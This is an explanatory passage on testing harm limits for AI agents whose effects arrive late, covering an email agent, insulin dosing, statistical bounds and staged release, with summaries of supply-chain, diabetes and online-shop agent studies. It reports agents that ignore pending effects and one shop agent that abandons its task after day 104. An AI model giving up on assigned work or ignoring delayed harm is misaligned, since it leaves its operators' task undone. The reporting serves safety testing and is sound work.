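In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot that it can't always see. The agent can use a turn to scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one episode, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

The email company might similarly pay the provider for a full complaint count. This is worth doing only if at least one possible result would let the agent do something it otherwise couldn't. In the example where the load is between 3 and 8 and the limit is 7, a count showing a load of 5 would let the agent send a useful batch.

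A weak observation may have to be repeated many times. In the two-state example, one "normal" report raises the lowest probability given to a low load from 40% to 54%. Reaching 95% takes six such reports in a row, even if the load doesn't change between reports. Their errors must also be independent, so the reports can't all come from the same unrepresentative sample of recipients.

More measurement doesn't help if the effect can't be observed. Late observations may not help much either, because last week's complaint count contains no information about batches that are still pending. Some measurements also add to the cumulative harm, such as a test email sent to find out how many people complain.

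Asking a person helps if that person has other information, can do something the agent can't, or has the authority to accept a risk. An employee might call the provider, postpone a campaign or arrange for old complaints to be cleared. Someone who only reads the agent's log will have no more evidence than the shield uses, and may approve each batch because it looks small. The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. In that case, the email agent should not send the batch.

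Stopping by default can be dangerous. Withholding all insulin can harm a person with type 1 diabetes, and a half-finished database change can be worse than either the old version or the new one. In such cases, the operator has to compare the risks of stopping with those of the other actions. The shields that Heck and colleagues describe always leave at least one action available, because they replace a blocked choice with the actions least likely to lead to harm. But they assume that the current state is known. When it is hidden, the safest action for one possible state may be dangerous in another.

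Suppose an insulin system has lost its glucose readings, and the operator accepts at most a 1% risk of serious harm (an invented figure).

| Action | Risk if glucose is low | Risk if glucose is high |
|---|---|---|
| Give a correction dose | 20% | 1% |
| Continue the usual basal rate | 3% | 2% |
| Give no insulin | 0.5% | 8% |

No action meets the 1% limit in both cases. Continuing the usual rate has the smallest worst-case risk, at 3%, so it is the most cautious choice until a new reading arrives. The operator should record each use of this fallback as a breach of the risk limit, because otherwise the system will appear to have stayed within 1% when it could not.

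## Testing a limit when the harm arrives late

A three-day trial of the email agent under its naive rule would end with 30 units sent, a load of 0 and no sign of trouble. To catch the mistake, a test has to run until the late effects arrive and push the limit harder than the agent usually would.

### How long to run a test and what to measure

If an agent takes the same amount of action every day, the load approaches its final level gradually. Counting from the day the first effects appear, the load needs n days to reach 95% of that level, where

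n = ln 0.05 / ln ρ, rounded up

With a carry-over factor of 0.8, n is 14, so a test of the email agent has to run until day 16. With a factor of 0.9, n is 29, and with 0.99 it is 299. If the load doesn't fade at all, it never levels off, so the test has to include as much activity as the operator intends to allow in total.

Limits that are too high will pass shorter tests. A limit of 3 units a day pushes the email agent's load towards 15, but the load doesn't exceed 10 until day 7. With a limit of 2.1 units a day, which is only slightly too high, that doesn't happen until day 16. The simulation also has to continue after the agent's last action, because the load may not have peaked. The naive agent stopped sending on day 3, two days before its load reached 24.4.

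In a simulation, the tester can read the true load, which the agent and its overseer can't see in real use. The tester should judge the limit by the true load because the software's log records only an estimate. If that estimate is 3 units too low, the log will show a load of 10 when the true load is 13.

A well-behaved agent may never come near its limit, in which case the test provides little evidence about the limit. The tester should therefore also run a script that takes as much as the limit permits, in the most harmful order. For a token bucket, the script should run at the refill rate for a long time and then empty the bucket in one batch.

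If an operator builds the simulator from the same response curve they used to set the limit, testing will reveal only programming errors. To find out what happens when the curve is wrong, the operator has to change the simulated system while keeping the limit fixed. Three delays, three carry-over factors and two levels of reading error give 18 combinations to test.

### How many runs are enough

If each run has a probability p of a breach, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to

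3/n

Thirty clean runs therefore leave a breach probability of up to 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring the bound down to 1%. With very few runs, the tester should use the exact formula, which gives 63% for three clean runs. A single breach raises the bound to about 4.7/n. (The figure of 1.8% given earlier for a shield with no failures in 200 runs comes from a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.)

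The bound holds only for independent runs of the length and under the conditions tested. Testing each of the 18 combinations 300 times would take 5,400 runs, which is feasible for a simple simulation but expensive if every decision requires a call to a language model.

The tester should report the worst runs as well as the mean, because an average within the threshold can hide individual breaches.

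### The Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measured how a simple budget affects agents whose actions take effect weeks later. They used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a factory supplies a distributor, the distributor supplies a wholesaler, and the wholesaler supplies a retailer. Players place an order with the next player up the chain once a week, but only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods arrive two weeks after the supplier ships them. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

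In the game, stock already on order corresponds to a pending effect. A player who runs short and ignores the stock on order will order the same goods again the next week, just as the naive email agent kept sending batches because its load was still 0.

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. In every run, customers ordered 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

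| Model, with no added controls | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues compared the agents with teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students, mainly in a 20-week version of the game. The students' average cost was $3,207. GPT-5 mini's was 33% lower without any help, and the best set-up, which used the Qwen model with a budget and shared demand data, cost 80% less. But a few expensive teams raised the student average. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's unaided average of $2,142. Long and colleagues also left out one team that spent $208,920. That is reasonable when comparing typical performance, but a test of a limit needs to include results like this.

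### How small differences grew

With identical demand and instructions, the Qwen agents' orders should have been similar in every run. The retailer's orders varied little, but the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew from week to week within each role. An unusual order changes stock levels and backlogs, which then change later orders. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip", and it persisted when they held customer demand at 4 cases throughout.

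Their simplified mathematical model shows how delay contributes. Each agent forecasts demand from the orders it receives and sets a stock target, which includes a random error with variance σ². With customer demand fixed, the variance of orders at stage k of the chain is at least

2σ² (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

λ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast, and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers, usually the delivery time plus one. If λ is 0.2 and delivery takes two weeks, Γ is 2.6 and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's orders. If delivery takes four weeks, the ratio is at least 91. The model allows negative orders, so these figures are only illustrative.

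A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order. Neither version reduced the variation between runs or eliminated extreme orders. They conclude that the agents make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting stock on order, so repeated answers often contain the same mistake.

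### What the budget did

The budget limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand. It worked much better on extreme costs than on the average.

| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending budget | About $1,240 (22% lower) | About $1,570 (45% lower) | 12% |
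| Further training on all four roles | $952 (40% lower) | $1,353 (52% lower) | 13% |

Reporting only the mean would have hidden half the benefit. However, 30 runs give only a rough idea of the extremes. No run with the budget cost more than about $1,570, but up to 10% of future runs could still exceed that.

In the 20-week game, a budget reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model. A tester who stopped at 20 weeks might have decided that the Qwen model didn't need a budget. The comparison is uncertain because Long and colleagues call the model Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the table of 20-week results.

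This is an action budget that the operator never replenishes, and the operator must estimate total demand to set it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose budget gives little protection and that a tight one can prevent the agent from responding to a real change in demand.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, runs several games at once and reinforces the decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games. One model learned from all four roles and then played each role separately. After training, no order in the 30 test runs reached 100 cases, even without a budget. Adding the budget improved the results only slightly. But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. The successful method therefore needs cost data from the whole chain. It also needs access to the model's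 parameters, which an operator using a commercial model often lacks.

Other changes had mixed effects. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered average costs by 7% to 38% in the 20-week game. Rewording the goal helped the older models. The paper describes the effect on newer models as negligible, but GPT-5 mini's average cost rose by 22%. An operator should therefore repeat the tests after changing an agent's instructions, even if the limit stays the same.

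### A second supply-chain study

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a 20-week Beer Game 32 times for each set-up, using DeepSeek and GPT models. The agents knew that weekly demand would be a random number from 0 to 8. Orders still varied more at each step up the supply chain, and the agents gave too little weight to stock already on order.

The two studies had conflicting results on sharing inventory data. Long and colleagues found that it helped little and often made the swings worse. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced the variance of orders in all four groups that used a single model, for example from an average of 31.4 to 13.7 with GPT-5. The studies used different models, demand patterns and ways of presenting the data, so an operator can't assume that either result will apply to another system.

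Jiang and colleagues also describe their agents as more stable than people. This is true on average, because a few human teams placed very large orders, but the typical difference was small. Without shared data, the median variance was 18.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.1 for GPT-4.1, compared with 20.5 and 30.9 in two groups of human players.

Making one agent more capable didn't reliably help. When only the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer used a stronger model and the agents didn't share data, that agent's costs fell but the total cost of the chain rose. A test therefore has to include every agent that adds to the load.

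### When the patient changes

An agent can also learn to stay within a limit on one system and break it on another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated diabetes patients. Their agents recommend insulin doses and meals at five-minute intervals. The simulator enforces several fixed rules, whatever the agent recommends:

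- At least 60 minutes must pass between insulin doses, and the same applies to meals the agent recommends.
- A patient can receive at most eight doses and seven meals a day.
- The simulator rejects a dose if the glucose sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, and normally rejects a meal if it reads above 200.

The agent sees how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. It sees blood glucose only through a sensor, whose reading lags behind the true level, can drift by up to 10% and sometimes drops out.

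Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on one child, one adolescent and one adult, in one-day episodes. They then tested the algorithms for seven days on those patients and on nine others in each age group. The targets were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and a risk index, which weights low glucose more heavily, below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the unfamiliar patients. Their average time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their average risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth did badly on both groups. Training on a single patient per age group makes this a severe test, but an operator with data from only one customer or one site is in a similar position.

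The fixed rules were in force throughout and didn't prevent the failures. Insulin acts for hours, so a 60-minute wait between doses still lets them accumulate. On the linear six-hour curve used earlier, equal doses an hour apart build up until the equivalent of 3.5 doses is active at once. The rule against dosing below 70 mg/dL depends on the current reading, so it stops new doses but doesn't affect insulin that has been given and has yet to act.

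Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts glucose over the next two hours and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would take it too low or too high. For type 1 diabetes, one of the eight algorithms met both targets without the shield, and six met them with it. But in type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable for three algorithms. These figures are averages across patients, so an operator responsible for each individual would also need the results for the patient who fared worst.

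### Feedback that arrives at different speeds

In real work, some feedback arrives immediately and some arrives late, and an agent may attend mostly to the immediate feedback. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop with both kinds. The agent chooses products, sets prices and manages cash for 365 days, with a chance to act every 12 hours. It can quickly see sales and changes in a supplier's prices, stock or delivery times, but refunds and bad reviews come later. When the simulator creates an order, it also sets how the customer will respond, but it hides the result from the agent until the refund or review appears.

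Late complaints also accumulate. They lower the shop's rating, in which older results gradually count for less. The rating behaves much like the email agent's load, except that a bad rating reduces demand for every product instead of triggering a block.

Shi and colleagues tested eight language models in two agent frameworks, running each pairing three times. In the runs they examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds.

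Many agents also became less active. Shi and colleagues looked at the 30-day period in which each player used the shop's tools least often. Human players used a tool at every opportunity even then, while the agents' averages ranged from 10.6% to 99.4% of opportunities. In one framework, Qwen3.7-Max did less overall, and checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its actions. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover and did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities.

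A 30-day test of a limit would have ended long before that agent gave up, and another agent might become more reckless instead of less active. An agent that has almost stopped working will also stay within nearly any limit, so the tester should check how often the limit blocked an action.

The results also show that a low rate of harm can still add up to a large total. Problems affected 12.5% of the human players' orders, a lower share than in 11 of the 16 agent set-ups. But the humans handled far more orders and paid an average of 5,622 yuan in fines, more than twice as much as any agent set-up. They also earned much more, and the best agent set-up finished with only 27.3% of their net assets. That set-up's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55.1% of the mean, although three runs are too few to measure this well. MerchantBench doesn't test caps on harm, so it shows how agents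 respond to late feedback but not which limit would control them.

### From simulation to staged release

A simulation includes only the effects that its designers thought of. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make their shield's predictions wrong. Their simulated patients also always follow the agent's advice. Jiang and colleagues note that the Beer Game leaves out the disruptions and complicated networks of real supply chains. In both Beer Game studies, the simulation records every cost, whereas real harm may go unreported. An operator can use the four studies' evidence about how limits and agents fail to design tests and decide what to watch for after release, but none of the studies establishes how often a deployed agent will cause harm.

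In a staged release, the operator starts the agent under a low limit and raises it only after late effects have had time to appear. Suppose the email agent starts with a limit of 1 unit a day, and the operator doesn't know whether the carry-over factor is 0.8 or 0.9. The load stays within 10 either way, but doubling the daily limit would be safe only if the factor is 0.8.

| When the operator checks | Load if the factor is 0.8 | Load if the factor is 0.9 |
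|---|---|---|
| Day 5, after three days of complaints | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Day 16, after 14 days of complaints | 4.8 | 7.7 |

On day 5, ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. By day 16 the difference is nearly 3 units, and an operator who finds a load of 7.7 knows not to raise the limit. The operator should base the waiting period on the longest plausible delay and the slowest plausible fading. If the factor could be 0.9, the operator should wait until day 31 for 95% of the effect to appear. The agent also has to use its full allowance during the wait, because a stage with little activity gives no evidence about a higher limit.

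When harm would affect each customer separately, the operator can also increase the number of customers in stages. If n customers have completed the waiting period without a breach, the breach rate could still be as high as 3/n, so adding another n customers could cause about three breaches on average. Doubling the total at each stage keeps that figure at three, whereas going straight from 30 customers to 300 could cause about 27. These figures apply if new customers resemble the earlier ones and their breaches are independent. If all customers depend on one mail provider, a single block could affect everyone, so the operator should increase total email volume in stages instead.

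The operator needs to set a stopping rule for each stage in advance, and the rule should include effects that have not yet appeared. If the model, instructions or tools change, the operator should return to an earlier stage. If nobody can observe the harm, a lack of complaints during a stage does not justify raising the limit.
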